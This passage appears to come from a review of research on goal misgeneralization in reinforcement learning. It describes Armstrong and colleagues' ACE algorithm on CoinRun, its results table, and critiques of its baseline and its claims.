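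Designers can also make a cue less salient without breaking its link to the reward. Marking the dish on one grid instead of six did this, and randomising the background textures in a maze might do it by making some colour channels less useful. This may help when the designer can't produce levels that separate the two cues. But if both cues still predict the reward perfectly, the agent can rely on either, and making one less salient only makes the agent more likely to use the other. The designer also has to weaken the right cue, because an agent meant to collect yellow things would be worse off if training made colour harder to use.

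### Learning two goals and asking which is right

Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, produces several goals that fit the training rewards and then chooses among them, rather than trying to make training favour one goal. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong works for Aligned AI, a company with a commercial interest in its success. The paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs but not how it generates the candidate goals, so other researchers can't fully check or reproduce the result.

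The agent first trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and recorded the first 50 steps in each without any reward information. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate in place of a real reward.

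The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

With so many test levels, these differences can't be due to chance in the choice of levels, but the researchers do not report repeating the training with other seeds. They describe ACE as more than four times better than the standard agent because it beat the moving-right policy by 16.2 percentage points, while the standard agent beat that policy by only 3.6. This ratio depends heavily on using the moving-right policy as the baseline. ACE beat the standard agent by 12.6 points, and it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

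The moving-right policy is also a poor baseline for telling whether the coin attracts an agent, because it doesn't try to avoid monsters or lava. As Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, the standard agent could beat it just by surviving longer. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline is better in this respect. Particular episodes give stronger evidence. In one, the ACE agent turned back for a coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. ACE also had extra practice in levels with moved coins, so a standard agent with the same amount of extra practice at reaching the end would have been a useful comparison.

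ACE doesn't require the designer to identify the proxy before training or to have a reward signal in the new environment. The designer does need examples from that environment that satisfy one candidate goal but not another, and a safe way to collect them. The right goal must also be among the candidates, and a person must be able to recognise it from a few images. Recognising it is easy when the candidates are a coin and a wall, but could be much harder if they differed only in which colour channel they used.
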